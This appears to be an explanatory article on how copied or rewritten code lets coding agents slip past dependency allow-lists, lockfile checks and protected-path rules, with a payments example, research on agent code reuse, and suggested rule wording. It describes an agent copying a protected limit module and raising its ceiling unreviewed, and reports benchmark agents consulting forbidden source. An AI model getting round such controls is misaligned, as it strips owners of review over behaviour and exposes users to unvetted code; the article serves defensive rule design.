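# Copied and rewritten code as a gap in dependency and path restrictions on coding agents

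## What dependency and path rules check, and how copied code passes them

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Teams often restrict coding agents with dependency rules, which limit the outside packages a project may use, and path rules, which limit the files an agent may edit. A dependency rule compares package names and versions with a list, and a path rule compares a file's location with a pattern. When an agent pastes in a library's source, copies a protected file to another folder, or writes new code that does the same job as either, the project's package list and the protected files don't change. The rules then have nothing to match, even though the project now relies on the kind of code the team wanted to control.

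### Terms

A project lists the packages it uses in a manifest, such as package.json for JavaScript or pom.xml for Java. A lockfile records the exact version of each package and a hash, a short string that changes whenever the package's contents change. The package manager reads these files and downloads the packages from a registry, a server that holds their releases. An allow-list lists the packages a project may depend on. A protected path is a file or directory that an agent needs approval to edit.

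The merge gate is the set of automatic checks and human approvals that a change must pass before it joins the main code. Some restrictions act earlier, in the harness, which is the program that runs the language model in a loop and carries out its requests. A harness can apply its own path rules. It can also run hooks, which are small programs that a user attaches to fixed points in the loop to allow or block actions.

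Vendoring means keeping a copy of third-party source code inside one's own repository instead of installing it as a package. Many projects do this openly, in a folder with a name like vendor/ or third_party/. A reimplementation is new code that does the same job as existing code and shares little or no text with it. Researchers sort the ground between a plain copy and a reimplementation into four clone types. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JC-Finder*, the description of a scanner for copied Java libraries, define them roughly like this:

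- Type 1: the text is the same apart from spaces, blank lines and comments.
- Type 2: the names of functions, classes or variables differ as well.
- Type 3: some statements differ, because someone has added, changed or removed them.
- Type 4: the code has a different structure but performs the same function.

Clone types describe how pieces of code resemble each other. Resemblance doesn't establish provenance, which is where the code came from, because two programmers who never saw each other's work may write similar functions for the same task. An independent implementation, a program written without access to the original, is therefore a useful control when a reviewer has to judge a suspicious likeness. Tools usually express likeness as a similarity score, the share of one program's tokens or fingerprints that also occur in another. Lineage tracking addresses provenance directly by recording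 which files an agent read before each write.

### One repository and three changes

Take a small Python service that sends money. Its manifest names two packages, requests and sqlalchemy, and the allow-list holds the same two. The lockfile may not change. The directory payments/ is a protected path, and the payments team must approve every edit there. It contains a module of about sixty lines, payments/limits.py, whose main function rejects large transfers:

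```python
MAX_TRANSFER = 10_000

def check_limit(amount):
    if amount > MAX_TRANSFER:
        raise LimitError(amount)
```

transfers/api.py, which handles incoming transfers, imports check_limit and calls it before each payment. Agents work in transfers/ every day, so the team has left that directory unrestricted.

**Change A** comes from a task that needs dates in several formats. A library for this exists but is not on the allow-list. The agent pastes about 200 lines of the library's source into utils/dates.py, which already held a few helper functions.

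In **Change B**, the agent copies payments/limits.py to transfers/limits.py and raises MAX_TRANSFER in the copy from 10,000 to 50,000. It then changes one import in transfers/api.py so that the transfer handler uses the copy. The original file is unchanged, but the handler no longer calls it.

**Change C** adds the function transfer_allowed in transfers/policy.py, and the handler calls it instead of check_limit. The new function looks up a ceiling for each type of customer and returns true or false. It has the same role as check_limit but shares no lines with it.

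In clone terminology, Change A is a Type 1 copy, and Change B is a Type 3 copy because one statement differs. Change C is at most Type 4. A Type 4 clone must behave the same way as the original, and none of the limit's owners has checked whether transfer_allowed rejects the same transfers.

### What each rule reads

The code-hosting platform GitHub offers a typical dependency check. GitHub's *Dependency review* explains that the check compares a project's manifests and lockfiles before and after a pull request, a proposed change that awaits review. It shows which packages the change adds, removes or updates, along with their licences and known vulnerabilities. By default, the check fails if it finds a vulnerable package, and a failure blocks the merge if the repository's owner has made the check compulsory. Its documented settings include an option to block particular packages, which it matches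 by name and version.

A team can also use a separate interface to report other dependencies to this check, such as those found only during a build. A tool or person must first know about them. With Change A, nobody has reported any dependencies, and the comparison is empty.

The security company Endor Labs coined the term "phantom dependency" for this in 2023, and Larson (2025), of the Python Software Foundation, also uses it. A phantom dependency is one that no packaging metadata, manifest or lockfile tracks, so common scanners and policy tools cannot discover it. Phantom dependencies are fairly common in ordinary software. When Zhao and colleagues ran the tool JC-Finder over nearly 8,000 popular Java projects, it reported copied libraries in 789 of them, about a tenth, and found 26% more libraries than the projects had declared. In a test on projects experts had labelled by hand, about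 three in ten of the tool's reports were wrong, so the real share may be lower.

A team can start by restricting paths in the agent's harness. Anthropic documents how its coding agent, Claude Code, applies rules such as Edit(/payments/**). The harness compares the path of each file the agent asks to edit with the pattern and blocks the edit if they match, regardless of the model or the prompt. The rule also covers common shell commands that write files, and it follows symbolic links, so the agent can't use a link elsewhere in the project to edit payments/limits.py. These rules don't cover scripts that open files themselves. For those, Anthropic recommends an operating-system sandbox, which also restricts access by path.

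Unlike a link, a copy has no connection to the original. Once the agent has read payments/limits.py and written the same text to transfers/limits.py, the new file's path matches no pattern. In Claude Code, a deny rule for payments/**, without the leading slash, matches a directory of that name at any depth, so it would also match a copy in transfers/payments/. Change B avoids this rule because it puts its copy in a folder with another name. The team could also forbid the agent to read payments/, which would hinder Change B, but the agent could then no longer look up what check_limit does while working on code that calls it. Change C would still pass, because the agent can write such a function without opening the original.

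GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file that assigns owners to path patterns. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub asks its owners for a review, and the repository can require one of them to approve the change before the merge. In the example, the payments team owns /payments/, but none of the three changes touches a file there, so the team receives no request. If the code owners file also has a catch-all line, another reviewer gets Change B and sees a new file of sixty plausible lines and one edited import.

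The push rules described in GitHub's *About rulesets* can reject any commit that changes files under a given path, before a pull request exists. They can also reject commits based on file extension, file size or path length. None of these criteria depends on what the code does or where it came from.

| Rule | What it reads | Why Changes A, B and C pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of two packages | Package names in the manifest | The manifest still names the same two packages |
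| Frozen lockfile | Whether the lockfile differs from the main branch | No change installs a package, so the file stays identical |
| Dependency review | Differences in manifests and lockfiles, with vulnerability and licence data for each package | There is no difference to look up |
| Edit rule in the harness | The path of each file that the agent asks to edit | The agent writes only to utils/ and transfers/ |
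| Push rule on payments/ | The paths of changed files in each pushed commit | No commit changes a file in payments/ |
| Code-owner approval | The paths of changed files in the pull request | The payments team owns none of the changed files |

In this case, each of these rules works as documented. An agent that tried to add the date library to the manifest, or to edit payments/limits.py in place, would trigger at least one of them.

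### YUL, a gate that acts on declarations

Newer gates built for coding agents have the same scope. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, November 2026) describes and tests one that addresses stale dependencies. An agent often recalls a version number from its training data, but the package has since had newer releases, some of which fix known vulnerabilities.

YUL runs as a hook in the harness. When the agent is about to write a manifest, YUL reads the new contents and looks up every package in its registry. It blocks the write if the manifest pins a version older than the latest release, gives a range that excludes the latest release, or names a package that does not exist. YUL then sends the agent a message with the right version, and the agent tries again. YUL treats install commands the same way, except that it allows a command without a version number because that command fetches the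 latest release.

The test covered 60 programming tasks in six package ecosystems, with three runs per task. Without YUL, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). YUL worked well for declared dependencies. In the runs with it, the agents switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale cases and in 52 of 54. Of the five misses, two involved a section of a Rust manifest that YUL does not parse, and one was a deliberate choice for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as unreliable, at times as a prompt injection (text planted to mislead it).

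The word "valid" matters for copied code because Sharma and colleagues set aside the runs in which the agent declared no dependency. The prompts asked for a feature and never mentioned a package. One, for example, asked for a script that does heavy array and matrix computations, and left the agent to decide whether to use the NumPy library or write the routines itself. The agent declared no dependency in 34 of the 180 Opus runs without YUL and in 36 of the 180 with it. Excluding these runs makes sense in a study of version numbers, but a team that relies on such a gate to control what enters its code would want to look at them, because the gate had nothing to check.

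They are not evidence of copying. JavaScript tasks account for 21 of the 34, and an agent may have used what the language already provides or written a few lines of its own. There is also no sign that the gate drove agents away from packages, since the number of runs without a declaration barely changed for Opus and fell from 40 to 31 for DeepSeek. An allow-list might drive more agents away, because it blocks the package altogether and leaves the task unsolved. YUL gives the agent a version to use instead, so complying is the easy way forward.

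### The harms that the rules stand for

Teams freeze lockfiles and restrict file paths to avoid four harms. The package list and the file path are convenient signs of those harms.

The most familiar dependency check is for known vulnerabilities. Scanners look up a package's name and version in a database of published flaws. Copied code no longer carries that name and version, so the lookup misses it. PointCloudLibrary, a library for processing 3D data, contained code copied from the compression library zlib with a flaw that zlib's maintainers had fixed, and the copy stayed unpatched for nearly nine years. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and measures how common the pattern is. It reports 17,314 commits in World of Code, a large archive of public version histories, that copied a file version with a catalogued vulnerability.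 Vendored libraries accounted for 88% of these commits.

A scanner can miss vulnerabilities in copied code even when the copy appears in the software's inventory. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, took a Java program containing a renamed copy of the logging library Log4j with two severe, well-known vulnerabilities. They described the program in two standard inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, each with and without a note naming the library the copy came from, and gave the four files to four scanners. No scanner reported the vulnerabilities without the note. With it, three of the four reported them from the SPDX file and none from the CycloneDX file. This is one component in one benchmark, so it shows that support for such notes is inconsistent but doesn't give an error rate. Change A gives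 a scanner less information than the Log4j copy did, because the pasted date code has no inventory entry of its own.

The same loss of identity leads to missed updates. A package manager can propose a new version of a declared package, but nothing does this for a copy. In a sample of 690,500 copying events, He and colleagues found that the content had a median age of 155 days when it was copied, and was more than a year old in 38.5% of cases. Age alone is weak evidence that a copy is outdated, since an old file may not have needed any changes. Repair times are stronger evidence. Where both the original fix and a later edit of the vulnerable copy are visible, the median gap between them is 640 days.

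Maintainers often have no record of where copied code came from. In the study, only 4.3% of all copies and 10.5% of vendored copies had a recorded source. The study matched whole files with identical content, so it would not have counted a fragment inside an existing file, as in Change A. Such fragments are unlikely to be better documented, because the closest category, copies of a few files of program logic, had a recorded source in only 2.2% of cases.

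Licence duties apply to copied code whether or not a manifest lists it. A licence may require a notice, or set terms that clash with those of the receiving project. For example, the forum software Discourse ships a file under the Apache 2.0 licence inside a repository under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, with no record of the file's origin. A study by He and colleagues confirmed 39 such conflicts among 326 candidates checked in prominent projects. That is 12%, so automatically comparing two projects' licences mostly raises false alarms, and someone has to read the file itself. Real conflicts do occur in widely used software, however, and a manifest-based check cannot detect them.

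Protected paths are meant to prevent unreviewed changes in behaviour. The payments team wants to know before the service starts to accept larger transfers. Requiring its approval for edits in payments/ achieves that as long as the limit in force is the one in payments/, which is no longer the case after either Change B or Change C.

The three changes carry these harms in different mixtures:

- Change A brings in third-party code, so it carries possible known vulnerabilities, missed updates and licence duties. Its effect on payments is nil, unless a payment depends on a date.
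- Change B raises the transfer limit fivefold without a word to the people who set it. It also brings missed updates into the team's own code: if the payments team later fixes a bug in payments/limits.py, the copy keeps the bug. The code belongs to the team already, so no new licence duty arises.
- Change C carries unreviewed behaviour, and it too will miss later corrections to the original. An advisory about a flaw in existing code does not automatically apply to new code, which may have flaws of its own. Had the agent rewritten a third-party library in this way, it would be a harder question which harms survive the rewrite.

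### Effect and intent

Each of these changes can be innocent. An agent may paste in a few date functions because the task needed them and the allow-list left no other way, or because its training data contains many examples of people doing the same. It may copy the limits module to separate two parts of a program, and it may write transfer_allowed without ever having opened payments/. Human developers copy for similar reasons. He and colleagues classified commit messages that described porting fixes between versions of a project, patching a library whose maintainers are slow to respond, splitting off a module, and keeping files for offline work. Java developers routinely rename and repackage libraries to stop two versions of the same library from colliding, as Rasheed and colleagues note. Rasheed and colleagues also predict, without measurements, that the practice will spread because AI code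 generators tend to write code inline where a person would have added a dependency.

Reviewers can seldom tell from a change why the agent made it, and the harms do not depend on the motive. The 50,000 limit lets the same transfers through whether the agent meant to avoid the payments team or was only tidying up the imports. Checks for copied code therefore look for third-party code that no manifest declares, or a second version of a protected function that is now used in its place. They will also flag harmless copies. Whether a team keeps a check switched on depends largely on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. He and colleagues warn that a flat ban on copied code would flag deliberate and necessary work, such as carrying fixes from one version of a project to another, and would still miss much of what matters for security and licensing.

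## How often agents copy or rewrite existing code in ordinary work

A check for copied code runs on every change an agent proposes, and most of those changes come from tasks where no restriction blocked the agent. If agents often duplicate code in such tasks, the check will often find duplicates unrelated to any restriction. There is no single measurement of this background rate, but researchers have counted the packages agents add and the functions they needlessly rewrite, and have studied copying by people for much longer.

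### New packages in agent pull requests

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Copilot and OpenAI Codex) opened in 1,832 public repositories. The pull requests come from the November 2025 version of AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and cover TypeScript (with JavaScript), Python, Go and C#. Agents added at least one library import in 29.5% of the pull requests, but added a package to a manifest in only 1.3%.

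The gap between the two figures has more ordinary explanations than hidden copying. Many changes need no package at all, and many imports come from the standard library, which ships with the language and needs no manifest entry. New imports include external libraries in 21.8% of the pull requests, but the project has usually declared those libraries already. For example, an agent that adds a page to a website built with React imports React again without changing the manifest.

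The study also didn't look for copied code. It would count a pull request like Change A, which pastes in 200 lines of date handling, as adding no dependency, just as it would a small bug fix. It had no human comparison group either. Twist and Zhang believe that people add packages more readily than agents do, and suggest that agents add fewer because they struggle with installation and version conflicts. If that is right, agents may sometimes write the code themselves instead, but nobody has tested this on the same data.

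The rate differs by language, from 6.1% in C# and 2.8% in Python to 0.2% in Go and 0.1% in TypeScript. The TypeScript figure comes from nine pull requests that added 95 packages in total, so most of those pull requests probably set up new projects. The figure is surprisingly low for a language whose users rely on many small packages, and the search patterns may have missed packages added one at a time. Twist and Zhang checked 100 file differences per language by hand, which is too few to reveal much about such a rare event.

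Taken at face value, the 1.3% figure means a manifest check has a new package to examine in about one of every 78 agent pull requests, but it doesn't measure what the other 77 contain.

### RepoReuse

Whether agents reuse a repository's existing code is easier to measure, because researchers can build tasks with a known opportunity for reuse. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which has 75 chains of tasks set in five established Python libraries. Each chain has five turns, and in each turn the agent has to write a new file with three functions.

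A language model wrote the tasks and a reference solution for each turn. Each reference solution has to call certain existing functions, which are the turn's reuse targets. From the second turn on, a reference solution calls on average 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns.

The agent begins every turn in a fresh session, but the files it wrote earlier stay in the repository. The task description lists the names, inputs and behaviour of the agent's earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them. It never lists the library's own functions, so the agent has to find those itself. Ma and colleagues ran 3,000 turns in all, using four models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only shell commands, and OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

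They used three measures of what the agent did with the targets:

- **Reuse** is the share of targets that the new code calls directly.
- **Recall** is the share of targets of which the agent read at least one line of source code during the turn. A target with recall but no reuse is one that the agent saw and left aside.
- **Re-implementation** is a rule for spotting rewrites. A target counts as re-implemented if the new code does not call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. Python's built-in functions don't count, and the rule skips targets that call fewer than three others.

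Suppose an existing function, settle_transfer, calls four others, which load an account, convert a currency, round an amount and write a log entry. If an agent writes a new function that calls all four but not settle_transfer, the rule counts the new function as a re-implementation. If the new function calls only three of the four (75%), the rule does not count it. The rule misses rewrites that also replace the helper functions, and it can wrongly count new code that uses the same helpers for another purpose. In the payments example, check_limit calls only LimitError, so the rule would ignore both its copy in Change B and its replacement in Change C.

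A chain counts as duplicated from the turn when the agent first re-implements a target. The share of duplicated chains rose for every combination of harness and model, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

| Harness and model | Reuse of the agent's own functions, turn 2 to turn 5 | Duplicated chains, turn 1 to turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.1% to 69.0% | 14.7% to 60.0% |
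| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.2% to 79.3% | 10.7% to 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Plus | 84.2% to 61.3% | 14.7% to 57.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 | 80.9% to 66.2% | 16.0% to 58.7% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.1% to 65.3% | 10.7% to 52.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.6% to 83.6% | 9.3% to 25.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.7-Plus | 82.9% to 58.9% | 21.3% to 69.3% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 83.1% to 69.5% | 13.3% to 50.7% |
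| Average | 83.9% to 69.1% | 13.8% to 50.8% |

The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% is close to what a constant rate of duplication would produce. Once a chain is counted as duplicated, it stays in the count, so the figure can never fall. If every turn independently carried the same 13.8% risk as the first, about 52% of chains would be duplicated after five turns. So duplicates accumulate in the repository, but the figure doesn't show that agents produce them more often as a chain goes on. For a team that checks each change separately, the more useful number is the rate per turn, which is roughly one in seven on tasks that offer several functions to reuse.

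Agents got worse at reusing their own functions within a chain. They read at least 98.9% of these functions in every combination, so they had not overlooked them. In one chain on the plotting library seaborn, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function at turn 4 that centres a column of numbers within groups. At turn 5 it read that function in full, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file. The reference solution took 68 lines because it called the existing function. The agent's file passed all ten tests.

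Between turns 1 and 5, the average share of the library's own functions that agents read fell from 83.6% to 35.4%, but the share they reused fell only from about 65% to 61%. The agents were calling functions whose source they had not opened in that turn, probably because their own earlier files already called them. An agent may therefore call a function without reading it, or rewrite one after reading it, which makes it harder to infer copying from a record of what the agent opened.

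#### Supplying the full source

Ma and colleagues also varied the information about earlier turns in the task description, using OpenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. With the usual list of interfaces, the agent reused 67.8% of its earlier functions. It reused 30.0% with no information about them and 29.2% with the complete source code of every earlier file. By the last turn, 69.3% of chains were duplicated with the list, 89.3% with no information, and 94.7% with the full source code.

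The list may have helped because it was short, because it came with specific encouragement to reuse its functions, or both. The source code came without that encouragement, though all three settings included a general line about reusing existing modules. Either way, having the source code in view was not enough to make this model use it.

With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files per turn and reused only 50.5% of the library's functions, compared with 58.9% without it.

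#### Limits

RepoReuse measures how agents respond to opportunities for reuse, and ordinary pull requests may contain fewer of them. Agents must deliver a new file without changing existing ones, which rules out some natural ways to extend old code. A sound design might not need the functions in the reference solution, but the benchmark still counts them as missed. Agents may also have had good reason to avoid their own earlier code, because they passed all tests in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination, and the faulty files stayed in the repository.

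The benchmark covers only Python and includes no models from Anthropic or Google. It also has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would have reused more code.

#### Agents and people in one repository

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in only one repository, using 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents. Each new function was compared with every function already in the repository. A model converted each function into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so functions that do similar jobs get a high similarity even if their text differs. A pull request's score is the similarity of its closest match, excluding functions that were only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

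These averages suggest that agents in this project wrote more code that resembled existing code than people did, though agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task. The averages don't measure what share of the code was duplicated or how many pull requests contained a real duplicate.

Huang and colleagues then looked at review comments in a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's, which they interpret as a sign that reviewers overlook duplicated logic. That is plausible, but they did not check whether reviewers of the most repetitive changes had noticed the repetition.

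Agents can also duplicate code they have just written. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports an audit of 18 runs in which the task called for a reusable library and a demo. In some runs, the agent put a separate version of the logic inside the demo. The tests ran the demo, so they passed without using the library.

### Copying by people

Copying was common in open source long before coding agents. *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) traced identical files across nearly 108 million projects in World of Code. Of about 16 billion file versions, 6.9% appeared in more than one project. About 80% of projects contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another. The method matches only whole, identical files, so these figures don't count edited copies or pasted fragments.

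The 80% includes copied images, licence texts and templates as well as program code, so it is not the share of projects that contain somebody else's program code. The researchers also surveyed 374 developers. Of 162 answers about why a copied file was needed, 39 named a specific function it provided, 30 named a resource such as an image or dataset, and 11 said it was part of a library. Developers who had copied files were not very worried about bugs in them, rating their concern at about 1.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

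Copying also varies by programming language. Within two years of their creation, 15.2% of C files were copied into another project, compared with 5.5% of JavaScript files. JavaScript has had the package manager npm since 2010, and copying of JavaScript files fell faster from around that time. Jahanshahi and colleagues present this as an illustration that needs further study. If people do copy less when packages are easy to install, that adds to the suspicion that a strict allow-list encourages copying.

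Even an exact match does not prove that someone copied a file on purpose. When He and colleagues classified their 690,500 copying events, 28.9% were generated files, common defaults or coincidences. Vendored libraries made up 7.0%, and small pieces of program logic 4.0%. A check that flagged every identical file would therefore flag many that nobody had copied on purpose.

It is also hard to tell from a match who copied from whom. In the survey by Jahanshahi and colleagues, 40% of the developers the method identified as copiers said they had created the file. Some may have reused their own work, or published a file that first existed in a private repository. Others may have forgotten copying the file, or been reluctant to admit it. Of the developers identified as creators, 39% said they had taken the file from somewhere else.

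### Copies and rewrites that a team wants

Among vendored copies whose commits gave a reason, He and colleagues found that about 70% were made because the original library was broken, slow to change or otherwise unable to meet the project's needs. Another 11% were made for offline use, reproducible builds or a similar policy. These shares exclude copies whose commits gave no reason, so they may not hold for vendoring in general.

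A newer reason for vendoring is to give coding agents source code to read. The Effect team advises users of its TypeScript library to copy the whole repository into a folder such as repos/. The team believes agents learn to use a library better from source code than from documentation. Installed packages are less suitable because they often contain compiled code, and many agents avoid the folder that holds them. In its sample instructions, the team tells the agent to treat the copy as a read-only reference and to keep importing the library from the normal package.

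A scanner for copied code will match the entire repos/ folder, although the library is also in the manifest and the program doesn't run the copy. A reviewer would learn more from checking whether application code imports anything from repos/, or whether text from that folder appears elsewhere. The second check will also find harmless copies. For example, Effect suggests asking the agent to write a short guide to common patterns, with examples copied or adapted from the library.

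Some developers rewrite libraries to reduce their dependencies. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) describe zerodep, a collection of 44 single-file Python modules that they developed with the help of language models. The modules use only the standard library, and most do the job of a popular package. A developer copies the file into a project instead of installing that package. Across the collection, this removes 88 indirect dependencies maintained by 128 accounts on the Python registry. Roughly two-thirds of the modules take at most twice as long to run as the original, and some are much faster, but the module for PNG images is 7 to 45 times slower than the usual library.

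Adding a zerodep module looks much like an agent's unrequested rewrite, because both put new code in the repository where a package would otherwise be and leave the manifest unchanged. But a zerodep file starts with a version number, a command fetches later versions, and the project's tests compare the module's output with that of the original library. A reviewer may find none of these when an agent has rewritten a package without being asked.

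### Copying under a ban

There is little evidence on whether agents copy or rebuild code because a rule forbids them to use or edit the original. None of the studies below counted copies made by agents in an ordinary repository with an allow-list or a protected path, so the rate there is unknown. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents try to pass tests and the rules forbid a shortcut.

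*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation. In one variant, the agents had internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine language-model judges looked for signs that an agent had consulted the original source code or wrapped the original program. By majority vote, they flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the flagged runs involved looking up source code, though the agents didn't necessarily copy it. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, so those rates are rough.

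*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a later study of ProgramBench, does record copying. The researchers told agents to write an original implementation, not to copy or vendor the original, and not to use the internet. One of the study's categories of violation is vendored source, in which the agent obtained the real project's code and built that instead of writing its own. The study gives no general rate of copying, since the researchers chose their main tasks partly because violations were less common on them.

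*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports individual cases of transcription. In one, an agent read the published solution to its task and submitted a nearly identical version, changing details such as comment wording and quotation marks. A text comparison would easily find a copy like this. Outside benchmarks, agents rewriting the Python library chardet read files they were not allowed to read, and a separate audit examined that case.

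*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether agents would add an unnecessary package. A file in the repository recommended an invented package for a job that the standard library could do. Three agents completed a total of 15 runs in each of three settings: no rules file, a one-page rules file, and a file of neutral text of the same length. They added the package only once, in the neutral-text setting. With so few additions, the test can't show whether the rules made a difference. It also couldn't have revealed copying from the package, because the package had no source code.

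An agent may also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When a long session approaches the limit of what the model can process at once, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average. They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions as they went along. The next summary after those instructions omitted 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or touch, but only 6.2% of the descriptions of features to build.

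The violations in ProgramBench began before the first summary, so forgetting does not explain how they started. The study of real sessions didn't measure what agents did after losing an instruction, but its findings mean that a ban given only in conversation may be lost before the agent reaches the file the ban was meant to protect.

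## Writing rules that cover copied code

Change A complies with "No new packages" because that rule covers only the manifest. It breaks "No third-party code without a declared origin", which covers the code itself, because the agent left no record of where the date code came from. Teams can likewise reword path rules to protect a decision rather than a directory. Changes B and C comply with "Do not edit payments/" because they leave that directory alone, but they break "only check_limit decides whether a transfer is too large" because they let another function decide.

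Rules like these are harder to check, because a package name or file path is no longer enough to show whether code breaks them. But a reviewer who finds a copy can point to a rule it breaks.

### Wording for the payments service

Many teams keep instructions for coding agents in a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness can pass to the model. For the payments service, the two rules might look like this:

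```text
Third-party code
- Do not add code copied or adapted from outside this repository
  unless the same change adds an entry to VENDORED.md with the
  source, exact version, licence and any edits.
- This covers single functions as well as whole files.
- If you need a package that is not on the allow-list, stop and ask.
```

Transfer limit
- Only check_limit in payments/limits.py decides whether the service
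  rejects a transfer because of its amount.
- Code elsewhere must call check_limit. Do not copy or replace it.
```

The words "or adapted" extend the rule to copies with renamed variables or edited statements. The rule includes the line about single functions because Change A put its code into an existing file. The last line, on third-party code, gives the agent a permitted way to finish its task, which a rule that only bans packages does not.

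Keeping declarations in a fixed file also lets the existing path rules apply to them. If the code owners file assigns VENDORED.md to the people who maintain the allow-list, they will get a review request for every declared copy, much as they would for a new package.

The rule on third-party code deliberately leaves out rewrites of a package, which some projects encourage. *Vendoring*, a guide for developers of add-ons to the design program FreeCAD, suggests rewriting a small piece of functionality as an alternative to bundling a library. A team that wants to know about rewrites could ask for a note naming the package the new code replaces.

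The transfer-limit rule covers rewritten code because it specifies which function decides whether to reject a transfer. It restricts only rejection, so that a web form can still warn a customer about a large amount before the request reaches the service. A rule that banned every other comparison with the limit would also flag that form.

An agent can't always comply with a duty to declare the source of copied code, because a language model may reproduce library code from its training data without opening a file and be unable to name the source. A team could accept "unknown" as an entry and have a person investigate, which is better than accepting an invented version number.

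### How many written rules a program can check

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, surveyed the instruction files of 64 popular repositories as they stood in May 2026. They split the files into 2,116 statements and counted 1,361 of them (64%) as policies, meaning that the statement requires, forbids or sets a condition on something the agent does. The rest describe the project. They then sorted the policies by what a check would have to observe:

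| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One action, such as a command or a file access | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several actions, with their order or the flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

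Rules on manifests and paths mostly belong with the 29%, because a single file write is enough to show whether they were broken. "No third-party code without a declared origin" and the rule about check_limit belong with the 38%. To check the latter, for example, someone has to read the transfer handler to see which function it calls. The better-worded rules are therefore harder to check, but rules that need this kind of check are the largest group in the survey. ActPlane enforces rules inside the operating system and does not inspect file contents, so it could not enforce either rule as worded.

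Most policies also leave out information that a check needs. Of the 1,127 policies that a program could observe in principle, only 26.4% spell out every command, path and pattern. The other policies depend on knowledge of the project (64.2%) or on the current task (9.4%). The third-party rule above names its declaration file, but a checker would still need a list of the existing folders that hold outside code.

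Two of the survey's examples are close to this problem. A single write can break "Never modify upstream source code", and detecting the violation requires a list of the folders that hold upstream code. An agent that copies an upstream file to another folder and edits the copy has arguably obeyed the rule. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on the task, because the approval may exist only in the current conversation. That wording also misses pasted code, since nobody would call it an update. A fuller version would be "Do not add or update third-party code, as a package or as a copy, without approval."

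The survey favoured AI-agent projects created after 2025, so the shares may differ elsewhere, such as in a bank's private repositories. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

### What counts as a declared origin

Software projects that accept code from strangers have had to define copied code for years. The strictest definition cited here comes from the email program Thunderbird. Its add-ons may not load code from the internet while they run, so each add-on must bundle its libraries. Thunderbird's *Vendoring 3rd party libraries* requires developers to declare every bundled library in a way that lets reviewers trace it to an exact upstream release.

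An author can do this in a file called VENDOR.md, which lists the path of each bundled file or folder with its source address. The address must lead to a specific release on one of four trusted hosts. A link to a branch or to the "latest" version doesn't count, because its contents can change. Three of the hosts draw on the npm registry, so Thunderbird can derive a package name and version and look them up automatically in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. Thunderbird can check that a file served straight from GitHub matches the original, but it can't look up vulnerabilities for that file automatically.

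Add-on authors may also declare copied libraries in package.json if the file gives exact versions or comes with a lockfile. The usual vulnerability lookup then works again, because package.json lists the library even though the add-on ships it as a copy.

FreeCAD is closer to the payments service because it has an allow-list of Python packages. Authors should vendor a package only if they can't use a listed one, get an addition to the list, or do without the dependency. Copying is acceptable when, for example, a package is too specialised for the list, the author needs only one or two of its functions, or the author needs a version that conflicts with the listed one. FreeCAD rules out copying packages that have compiled parts or unclear licences, and libraries that are large or change quickly.

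Under these conditions, Change A's author would first have to ask for the date library to be added to the allow-list. If the library were unsuitable, copying a few functions with attribution could be fine. The notes beside the copy would give the package's name and registry link, the exact version or commit, any modifications, and the reason for vendoring. The reason is useful in an agent's change because a reviewer can check it. If the reason given is "not on the allow-list", the reviewer can easily confirm it, but it isn't enough under FreeCAD's policy.

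One of FreeCAD's exceptions would make a poor rule for agents because it treats a forked and modified copy as the add-on's own code rather than as a dependency. Read literally, the exception would let an agent change one line of a copied library and stop declaring it as a dependency, even though the other lines would keep any flaws they had. FreeCAD also asks authors to record modifications to vendored code, but it doesn't explain when a patched copy becomes a fork.

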